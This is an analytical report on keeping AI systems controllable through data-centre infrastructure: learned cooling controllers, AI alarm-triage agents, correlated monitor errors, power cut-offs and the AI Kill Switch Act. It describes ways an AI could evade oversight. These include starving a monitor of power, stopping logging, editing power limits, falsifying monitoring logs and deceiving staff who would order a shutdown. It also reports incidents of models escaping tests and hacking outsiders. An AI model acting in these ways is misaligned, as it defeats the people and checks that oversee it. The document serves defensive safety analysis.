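If warmer water is the only change, going back is easy: the operator cools the water to 38°C and then switches controllers. It gets harder once the owner has found a use for the savings. Take a 100 MW site where the chips use 70 MW, cooling 20 MW and everything else 10 MW. Warmer water reduces the cooling to 15 MW, and the owner spends the other 5 MW on more chips. Running the water cold again would now take the site to about 106 MW, so the owner has to turn off one chip in fifteen first. If the builders had also left out the chillers that the warmer water made unnecessary, the old controller could cool only 52.5 MW of chips, and 30% of them would have to stop. (This assumes that cooling power rises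 in proportion to heat.)

Phaidra advertises both kinds of saving. Its March announcement describes moving power from cooling to chips, and its operator's account lists "less cooling infrastructure required overall" among the results. InfraPartners and Phaidra plan to integrate the controller into prefabricated data centres, so some buildings may never have run without it.

Owners have strong reasons to use up the margin. The joint white paper says that "every watt that isn't being used for valuable token generation is a wasted watt". Phaidra estimates that each 1% of inefficiency at a one-gigawatt site loses about $2 billion in revenue, so keeping 5% in reserve would cost about $10 billion. This is a seller's estimate, but even a tenth of that amount would make idle chillers hard to justify.

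Nvidia points out that racks designed for coolant at 45°C do not need an AI controller, which it calls "an optimization on top of that", so dependence on the controller is a choice. An owner can keep the old plant and use the controller only to lower the electricity bill, as Google did. But the choice may be hard to reverse for a whole site. Nvidia recommends sizing the cooling at each rack for the chips' highest power setting, but the building's main water loop only for a lower, more efficient one, so the main loop would fall short if every rack ran at its highest setting.

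### What this does to limits on an AI system

Chips slow down or stop when they overheat, and they stop when a breaker cuts their power. Most failures in cooling and power equipment therefore restrict an AI system along with everything else that depends on that equipment.

The damage to safeguards is less direct. In 2018 an operator with a vague suspicion about the controller could switch it off and just use some more electricity. An operator who has to shut down 30% of the chips first will want proof, and will probably have to ask a manager who has promised that capacity to customers. The override still exists and would pass an inspection, but people are less likely to use it in time.

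Some failures could also weaken the oversight of an AI while leaving the AI running. Nvidia's design has a separate air-cooling loop for support equipment. If the servers that keep the logs are on that loop, a controller that let them overheat could stop the logging while the liquid-cooled racks kept running. Power allocation could target oversight more precisely. If a monitoring model and the model it monitors run on chips in the same power group, whoever sets the power limits can deprive the monitor of power.

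A separate electricity meter can also expose a server that is reported as off but is still running. DPS checks its results mainly against readings that the GPUs report, and Nvidia describes site meters only as an additional signal "where available". An outside inspector would want to rely mainly on a meter that neither the AI system nor the power software can write to.

### How closely the controller and the model are related

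Judged by its design alone, a narrow cooling controller such as Phaidra's is close to the bottom of the five-degree scale of sharing set out earlier. It learned from temperature, flow and power readings, and it produces settings for pumps and valves. It shares no weights and almost no training data with a language model, so there is little reason to expect the two to make the same mistakes. It would also have no motive to help a language model escape its limits.

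The two sides share a supplier, Nvidia, which makes the chips and the power software and helped to build the simulation in which Phaidra trained its controller. Nvidia also co-developed Utilidata's module and has invested in the company. Utilidata says that its module and Nvidia's own controls on the server together give "redundant, distributed visibility and control". These two layers are redundant but not diverse, so a flaw in Nvidia's parts or assumptions could affect both.

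The scale also does not capture that the constrained model supplies some of the controller's information. Phaidra's controller responds to rack power, which depends largely on the model running on the racks. A model that could schedule its own jobs could produce sudden power spikes at any time. Since the controller learns on the live system, those spikes would also become part of its training. No one has reported a model doing this, and the local limits should contain most of the effect.

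The link is much closer if a language-model agent sets the limits. Phaidra says it uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for control and language models for tasks such as analysing sensor data, and its Prism assistant is read-only where Aligned Data Centres uses it (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*). That division is sensible, but DSX Exchange, Nvidia's system for passing signals between computers and building equipment, includes a gateway for AI agents, and Nvidia describes it as "enabled for agentic interfaces". On 1 December Nvidia also promoted DSX as a way to connect energy management with the software that slows or pauses AI workloads. Once an agent can write to these systems, it can affect which models keep running.

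One optional number in the pilot's configuration file lets DPS plan for more power than the operating limit, and an agent could change it during routine tuning. Setting it to 10 raises the planning limit from 405 kW to 445.5 kW. Nvidia tells operators to change such settings in small steps, one kind at a time, and to undo any change that causes trouble. The agent's edit would be much like the loosened robot force limit that DeepMind's outside reviewers imagined. If the agent were a copy of the model running on those racks, the safeguard would depend on the same weights as that model, even if the controller underneath were simple.

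Researchers are also testing learned control of larger parts of the cooling system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, lets learning systems adjust the coolant flow to groups of servers and replaces the cooling tower's usual rules with a learned supervisor. If one agent controlled every stage from the chip to the tower, its mistakes could affect all of them at once, so an independent limit at any stage would matter more.

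### What stays fixed in hardware

According to Nvidia's documentation, DPS leaves power spikes lasting milliseconds to hardware, and facility controls and electrical protections remain responsible for the physical equipment. Whether an AI could interfere with those protections depends on how they work.

| Protection | What makes it act | Can software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical breaker | The current's own heat or magnetic force | No; someone has to go to the panel |
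| Electronic breaker | A small processor compares the current with stored settings | Sometimes, if a network reaches the settings |
| Thermal protection in a chip | Temperature sensors on the chip | Often in part, through firmware |
| Utilidata's module | Rapid measurements of rack power | Yes |
| DPS | Power readings, every few seconds | Yes |
| CoreWeave's rack valve | Flow, temperature, pressure and leaks | Yes |

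A cut-off can move into software without anyone thinking of it as a safeguard on AI. One example is Valvey, a programmable valve assembly that CoreWeave describes on each rack, which can isolate the rack from the cooling loop and perform an emergency shutdown. Nvidia's Rubin systems have no fans, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, so a rack without coolant soon has to stop. Whoever controls the valve can therefore shut the rack down. A hand-operated valve beside it would let people do the same if the software failed or an agent had taken it over.

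Mechanical breakers are the most independent item in the table, but they open to protect cables from excess current. An AI system that stays within a breaker's rating can run indefinitely without tripping it. A breaker can serve as a limit on AI only if a person or another device opens it deliberately, and backup generators can complicate even that.

Owners could restore much of the lost independence with a simple interlock. In the four-rack example, a relay with no link to the data network could disconnect the fourth rack whenever the total current stayed above the limit for a few seconds, or whenever the power software stopped sending a regular signal. The other three racks can run at full power within the power budget, so operators could switch the software off without first deciding what to shut down. The owner would still have the extra capacity on ordinary days, and would lose one rack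 instead of four when the relay tripped.

Cooling has no equally cheap fix, because a relay cannot replace chillers that nobody installed. Owners can at least measure their dependence on the learned controller by switching it off under full load, say twice a year, and recording how many chips they must shut down to keep the rest cool. Nvidia suggests rehearsing failures and maintenance with DPS active, but a drill with DPS off would reveal more. If the number of shutdowns rises between drills, the owner is using up the margin that the override depends on.

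## AI agents that read alarms and logs

An operator who has kept enough spare capacity to override an AI system still has to notice a reason to override it. At some data centres, an AI agent now reads the alarms before the operator does.

### One alarm, from sensor to decision

Nvidia's *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management with NVIDIA Nemotron* describes a design for an agent that investigates machinery alarms one at a time. Suppose an AI company uses it to monitor a safeguard. Staff have ordered a rack of servers to be switched off, and the management software reports that it is off, but a separate electricity meter shows it still drawing 40 kW.

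1. The meter sends its reading to the monitoring system. If the meter is broken, or someone has falsified its readings as the Stuxnet attackers did, there is no alarm to follow.
2. Software cleans the readings, averages them and stores them in a database. A rack that runs at 40 kW for six seconds in every minute averages 4 kW, so an alarm set at 5 kW on the one-minute average never trips.
3. The agent searches the manuals, the rack's history and its own record of past cases. If it once filed a similar alarm as a faulty meter and nobody corrected it, it may well find that case and reach the same conclusion.
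4. The agent checks whether the signal is real, then writes down what it observed, the likely cause and a recommended action. "Rack 14 is still running" can become "the meter on rack 14 probably needs recalibrating".
5. A gate compares the recommendation with the company's policy and the agent's confidence. Confident recommendations within policy go out automatically. The rest go to a technician, with the evidence attached.
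6. The technician decides whether to act.

The gate helps when the agent is unsure, but it does not stop mistakes the agent is confident about. The company could require every alarm from a safeguard to go to a person. That rule would have to use the alarm's original code, because the alarm from rack 14 would count as routine maintenance if the rule used the agent's description.

Even when the alarm reaches a technician, the agent's explanation arrives with it, so Ghanem's point applies here about reviewers who see the machine's verdict first. Time pressure adds to the problem. Nvidia wants an answer within seconds because the operator is "waiting for this row to turn green".

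Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a similar service for data centres, which diagnoses the cause of an alarm, recommends a response and reduces unnecessary visits by technicians. Avoiding visits saves money, but a technician at rack 14 would have seen that it was on.

### What Nvidia's agents read and what they may change

*How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (Nvidia, November 2026) describes how agents diagnose faults in Nvidia's own GPU clusters. An engineer types a question in a chat window, and a central agent calls on specialist agents for hardware, job recovery, cluster management and other areas. The agents read data on computing, networks, hardware and job scheduling that engineers would otherwise have to compare across several dashboards.

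What the agents may change is less clear. The lessons Nvidia lists from production include keeping investigations read-only, to build trust, and showing the agents' reasoning so that engineers can review the evidence before they act. But a diagram of the system also has it running commands to fix problems. Each agent works through a set of approved tools, so the real answer at any site depends on which tools the owner approves. (The list of lessons comes from an AI-written summary at the top of the post, under which Nvidia warns that such summaries may be incomplete.)

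Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent, according to Converge Digest, collects data from GPUs without changing the machines, but the company's Autonomous Job Recovery software can diagnose problems with jobs and take corrective action to reduce downtime. Such software could treat an emergency shutdown as a fault and restart the job on other machines unless the owner marks the shutdown as deliberate.

These tools increasingly rely on a shared map of the site. In October, Nvidia launched Minerva, which combines data from GPUs, networks, storage and job schedulers into one map of the infrastructure and uses AI models to interpret it. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) explains that operators can use the map to trace a slow training job to the component that causes it. This is an advantage over separate dashboards, but if the map wrongly lists a rack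 as retired, every tool that relies on it may ignore that rack.

Nvidia's cluster agents, its alarm agent and the service described in Data Centre Magazine also share a family of models, Nvidia's open Nemotron models. If a site used Nemotron to read both the cluster's logs and the building's alarms, a pattern that the model tends to miss could go unnoticed in both.

Nvidia's list of lessons contains no error rate. ResolveAI, which sells agents that investigate faults in live software, has published its own figures. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* reports that training raised the share of hard incidents its model diagnosed correctly in a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%. The model presumably does better on easier incidents. The company also runs five investigations and combines them. If the five failed independently, at least one would be right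 for 91% of hard incidents, but the same model examines the same system each time, so the investigations probably share errors. Something must also pick out the right answer. ResolveAI's product responds first when an alert fires, closes what it can and contacts an engineer only when needed.

### Prism, which reads but does not act

Phaidra's Prism, the read-only assistant that Aligned Data Centres is deploying across its sites, has less power than that. Salivio reports that Prism takes in operating documents and data from the systems that manage the building and monitor its electrical power. It looks for early signs of trouble, helps find causes and answers operators' questions in plain language.

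Read-only access is a worthwhile limit because it prevents Prism from opening a valve or raising a power limit by itself, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. But Prism advises operators who can make these changes. If it wrongly reports that a sensor is faulty and recommends silencing it, an operator who follows that advice makes a change that Prism had no permission to make.

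Prism also affects what operators know. Older monitoring tools mostly show raw data, while Prism is marketed as picking out what matters. An operator who relies on that selection will look at the raw readings less often and gradually lose the habit of comparing them.

Operators may not believe everything an AI reports. O'Brien (2025), in *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk*, reported that trust in AI for operational decisions had fallen for three years, and advised data centres to have fail-safes and to escalate risky steps to people. Distrust can lead operators to question a strange message, but it doesn't help them notice an alarm the agent has dismissed, because their screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong. The simplest way to check for dismissed alarms is to set off test alarms without warning the agent and count how many reach a person.

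### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

One remedy is to have a second model check the agent's conclusions, but this helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Two large-scale studies in 2025 measured how often different models do so.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

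| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies reduces this agreement only slightly. Two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm, with other measured features held constant. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models.

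For alarms, this kind of agreement is worse than a miss because it looks like confirmation. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 10% of alarms. If their mistakes were independent and they chose at random among three wrong explanations, both would give the same wrong explanation for one alarm in 300. If both were wrong on 5% of alarms and agreed on 60% of those, as on Helm, they would give the same wrong explanation for about one alarm in 33.

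In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

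The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

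Stronger models do not solve the problem, because their mistakes are more alike. Goel and colleagues found this when they sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers. As models improve, people will find it harder to spot their errors and will rely more on AI checkers, which may be getting worse at catching those errors.

Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a cluster's logs. An agent that doubts a diagnosis can take another reading, and checking an explanation may be easier than producing one. Still, these results are a good reason to measure how often a second model catches the first one's errors before counting it as a separate safeguard.

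### Agents in teams check less

Nvidia's specialists work as a team, which creates a problem that single agents don't have. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the result showed which one the agents had favoured.

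With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different job, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

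The sepsis results fit best with diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news job.

Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the agents' records and label these behaviours, so here too the model reading the records was related to the agents. They required it to support each label with a quotation. The gap doesn't depend on those labels, because it was measured by running the software on patient records.

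Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

Nobody has run this experiment on agents that read alarms, and the study covered only Claude models. But the meter on rack 14 is the sort of problem that specialist agents could miss because each sees only part of it. A hardware agent might see a metering fault, and a scheduling agent might see a rack with no jobs on it. Nvidia's system compares evidence across areas, which should help. The owner should also make one named person responsible for every alarm from a safeguard, however many agents have looked at it.

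### Why people can't simply read the logs themselves

The argument for AI monitoring is mainly that there are too many alarms and logs for people to read. Nvidia says that technicians often face hundreds of alarms an hour. If 300 alarms arrived every hour and each took two minutes to handle, ten people would have to work without a break to keep up. AI agents produce far more log entries than machinery produces alarms. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that in one incident, about 12,000 AI agents coordinated their actions faster than people could follow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three people who investigated the incident independently, said there was so much data that it was physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI.

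The monitoring in place this summer was too slow. In the incidents known by early August, AI models under test hacked or deceived outsiders, and detecting this took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

According to Inc. Russia, the technology writer Simon Willison warns that a hostile model may suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive that model. He says models have already worked together to mislead a checking system. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools, and he thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its network closely enough.

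Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute supports his worry. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### A fixed alarm on its own wire

Greenblatt and Willison can both be right, because a site can use AI to read most of the data and keep a few simple alarms that don't depend on the AI. For rack 14, a second sensor on the power cable would feed a relay that closes whenever the current exceeds a fixed value. Turning a key to "off" would arm the alarm. If the rack then drew power, the relay would ring a bell in a staffed room over a wire separate from the data network. The AI could still read the ordinary meter and offer an explanation, but it could not silence the bell.

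The separate wire matters as much as the fixed threshold. Suppose the relay detects 70% of real problems and the AI independently detects 80%. If either can alert a person directly, the person learns of 94% of the problems. If the relay's signal goes to the AI instead, and the AI passes on 80% of what it receives, the person learns of only 56% through that route.

The alarm also needs its own sensor, because a false reading from a shared one would reach both the relay and the AI. After a few false alarms, somebody will want to raise the alarm threshold, perhaps on the AI's advice. Raising it should require physical access to a locked box and two signatures.

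A fixed alarm detects only conditions that someone anticipated. A model that smuggled data out slowly would stay below any sensible limit on network traffic, but an AI that reads the logs is more likely to notice the pattern. Fixed alarms should therefore cover a few conditions that are plainly wrong, such as power on a rack that should be off, an open enclosure or a log that has stopped recording. If ten alarms each went off falsely once every two months, there would be a false alarm about every six days, which is rare enough for someone to inspect each one in person.

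The owner can also use the bell to test the AI. Each time the bell rings for a real problem or a planned drill, staff can check whether the AI reported it and how it described the event. After a year or two of these checks, the owner could calculate the AI's error rate on the most important alarms.

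## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

If an alarm shows that a rack is running when it should be off, staff can cut its power. This is the simplest physical safeguard, and unlike a licence-based lock in a chip, it needs no secret key. The hard parts are getting someone to order the cut, relaying the order to the right switch, and making sure no other power source takes over.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut an AI system's power quickly and lawfully, even if the government decided that the system had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

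### Six rungs

The paper lists the possible responses in order, ending with the costliest and least precise. The last column below, which is not part of the paper's list, marks where AI systems already take part or easily could.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | AI agents read alarms and logs |
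| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about | Agents use credentials in their ordinary work |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | Recovery software can restart stopped jobs |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Agents can connect to power and cooling software |
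| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Unclear, because many separate companies are involved |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad | Software coordinates batteries and generators, and an AI could run it |

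The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

A power cut would be most useful in mid-sized emergencies. In a threat to civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In the paper's more modest example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a colocation centre, a building that houses many customers' computers. The developer has no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

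In that example, the best switch is the breaker that feeds the firm's rented racks. It belongs to rung 4, and the building's operator controls it. Disconnecting the whole building from the grid would also threaten the other customers, which gives a judge or a utility a good reason to hesitate.

### One deception, several failures

Colgan and colleagues give four ways the upper rungs could fail, leaving cutting grid power as the only option. The developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have compromised the developer's systems, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

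A capable AI could cause several of these failures at once, which would make them a common-cause failure. It could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, break into the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody saw a need for one. The paper therefore treats a failure of all four kinds together as something a hostile system would try to arrange rather than a coincidence. How often an AI could succeed is unknown, because the paper relies on reasoning and an invented scenario and has no failure record to draw on.

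False monitoring does the most damage because every other response depends on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose detection works nine times in ten, and so does each of the other five responses. If those five fail independently, at least one will work in 99,999 of every 100,000 cases where people try them all. People will still stop the system in only about 90% of cases, because in the rest nobody tries. Adding a seventh response as a last resort would prevent almost none of these failures, while raising detection to 95% would halve them.

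Warnings from outside the operator's own logs, such as from a separate electricity meter or the victims of an attack, could provide that improvement. But false logs can also delay people who have been warned. A hospital that traced an attack to the hacking firm would have to convince the firm, the building's operator or a court, and the firm would in good faith produce records showing that its agent had done nothing.

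### The building keeps running

The paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the AI, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The AI may be hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

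Backup power is a more surprising obstacle, because it hinders a shutdown without any help from an AI. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The grid in northern Virginia has had several such failures, the largest this summer.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a fault struck a high-voltage line on the grid run by PJM, a regional grid operator. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load switched to backup power. Nobody had ordered the data centres to leave the grid. According to the American Public Power Association, 2,970 megawatts switched first. Losing so much demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second wave of load to switch.

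The equipment responds in stages.

1. Capacitors in the newest servers smooth out changes within milliseconds.
2. Batteries take over in under a second.
3. Generators start and pick up the load before the batteries run down.

Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* describes these overlapping layers and the supervisory controller that coordinates them. Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) also describes the fast electronic switch that moves the computers from one supply to another. The whole sequence is automatic because servers can't run without power while someone starts a diesel engine.

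Some sites' controls count grid disturbances, and three within a minute will typically switch the site to backup power until staff reconnect it to the grid by hand, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. After a similar event in July 2024, the load did not return to the grid for hours, as Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environment department, reports that data centres ran on backup power for several days after a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025.

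A utility that opened its own breaker to stop a rogue AI would probably set off the same sequence. The computers would keep running, and the switch to backup could warn the AI that someone was trying to stop it.

Some new sites barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge counts 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site generation as their main supply. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Cutting the power to such a site would mean closing the valve on the gas pipeline instead of opening the grid breaker, but that may not be enough either. When the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the site ran on diesel generators.

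Suddenly cutting off a very large site also affects everyone else on the grid. PJM says that the July event did no significant harm to reliability, but that voltage and frequency swung widely. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, is expected to need about 3,200 megawatts, which is 84% of the load lost that morning. A utility would have reason to reduce power to such a campus in steps, which would take time.

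### By hand or by command

The power has to be cut between the backup supply and the computers. A breaker at the head of a row of racks does this because all current from the grid, the batteries and the generators passes through it. The breaker's independence depends on who or what opens it.

A person at the panel can open a simple mechanical breaker by moving its handle, which releases a spring that pulls the contacts apart. Software cannot prevent this, and the person can see the racks go dark.

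A remote command takes a longer route.

1. An operator logs in to a management program and selects the racks.
2. The program checks the operator's permissions and sends the command over a network.
3. A controller near the breaker receives the command and energises a coil.
4. The coil releases the same spring.
5. A sensor reports the result, and the operator's screen shows the racks as off.

Opening a breaker remotely ends in the same physical movement as opening it by hand, but an AI could interfere with every earlier step. An agent with administrator rights could remove the operator's permissions or block the command. The breaker's controller also has the same weakness as a server's management controller, because altered firmware could ignore the command or falsely report that the racks are off.

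Switching breakers off remotely is much faster than doing it by hand. If each breaker on a 3,200-megawatt campus fed 2.5 megawatts of equipment, the campus would have 1,280 breakers, and ten people taking two minutes per breaker would need more than four hours to switch them all off. A single model would seldom occupy the whole campus, so fewer breakers would usually be involved, but staff would first have to know which ones fed the hardware running it, and they would probably look that up in software.

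A button wired directly to the breakers is a good compromise. Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button for fires. It sends current along its own wires to trip the breakers, including those downstream of the batteries, and need not involve the data network. One button per hall would let a few people stop a large site in minutes. The owner would need to prevent later upgrades from connecting the wiring to the building's management software, and to press the button in occasional real drills.

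An AI could also deceive the person who is meant to use the button or the handle. Even if it could not open the circuit between the button and the breaker, it could send a convincing message saying that the emergency was over, or that pressing the button would shut down a hospital's systems. Staff could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that only a named person, speaking to them face to face, can cancel an order to cut the power.

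### Powers meant for blackouts

Governments and grid operators already have some powers over data centres' electricity, but these powers were designed for shortages. In January 2026, before a winter storm, the US Department of Energy authorised two grid operators to direct data centres to run entirely on their own generators, as Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports. An order on 18 May gave the grid operator PJM similar authority as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. According to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in part of PJM's territory, PJM first warns large customers to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. It issued such a warning on 2 July but did not order the switch.

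These orders free electricity for households while the computers keep working. As a way to stop an AI, they achieve nothing.

Authority to go further exists in some places but not others. According to Slashdot, PJM has said that it cannot curtail power to data centres without the cooperation of state governments. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that allows utilities to cut off data centres in grid emergencies, but an escaped AI is a different kind of emergency. The Spokesman-Review traces the law to forecasts of rising demand and memories of a deadly winter storm.

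A contract can let an outsider cut a data centre's power even where the law does not. Under OpenAI's agreement for the Georgia campus, the utility could reduce the electricity it delivers by up to 1,000 megawatts at times of high demand, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The campus would keep the other 2,200 megawatts, and OpenAI says its sites could use batteries and on-site generation to smooth changes in demand. Still, the agreement shows that an AI company will let an outsider reduce its power if the terms are clear. A similar clause could let a regulator's inspector open the breakers between the batteries and the servers.

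### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own model was responsible. According to Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*, OpenAI realised this at least a week after the first signs of trouble.

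Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems | AI whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices |
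| Companies | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required abilities | Stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, shut the system down |
| Triggers for an order | Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million; concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; loss of control |
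| Reports | Within 15 days of learning of an incident |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| Appeals | The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force; it can later go to a federal appeals court |

The triggers apply only outside structured testing. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving services to an earlier version.

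No clause in the bill requires the means of shutdown to be independent of the model. A company could let the model write the shutdown software, operate the servers that run it and read the logs that show whether it worked, and still comply. The bill mentions a model subverting a shutdown mechanism only as an event that allows the government to issue an order. By then, the mechanism needed to carry out that order may already have failed. The bill also does not mention electricity, so a company could comply using software alone.

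Verification has the same weakness. After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, officials must check by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry, the data that machines report about themselves, would be enough on its own, but a compromised system could falsify it. The text also does not require regular tests of the switch before an emergency.

The Secretary could fix much of this without a new law, because the bill leaves the detailed requirements to annual rules. One rule could require the shutdown to work even if every system that the model can write to, or helped to build, is hostile. Another could require a yearly drill in front of an inspector with a separate power meter.

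Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. The criticism only partly applies to this bill, which does require a working capability. But the bill would work poorly in their own example. The mid-sized hacking firm would probably earn far less than $500 million from its agent, and the developer, which might well meet that threshold, has no control over the machines. The bill might also exclude a model that a company used only internally, since its definition covers companies that make the technology available to others.

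The fines would be hardest on the smallest companies covered. A firm with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would soon ruin it. For a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue, and its managers might pay it for a few days while they argued that the order was a mistake.

Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because AI agents were still hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. A more drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and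 temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

### Would a kill switch make things worse?

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a kill switch would itself be dangerous. A switch that can turn off a widely used AI system is an obvious target for criminals and hostile governments, and an attack would do more damage as hospitals and banks came to depend on that system. A government could also misuse the switch against a company it disliked. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

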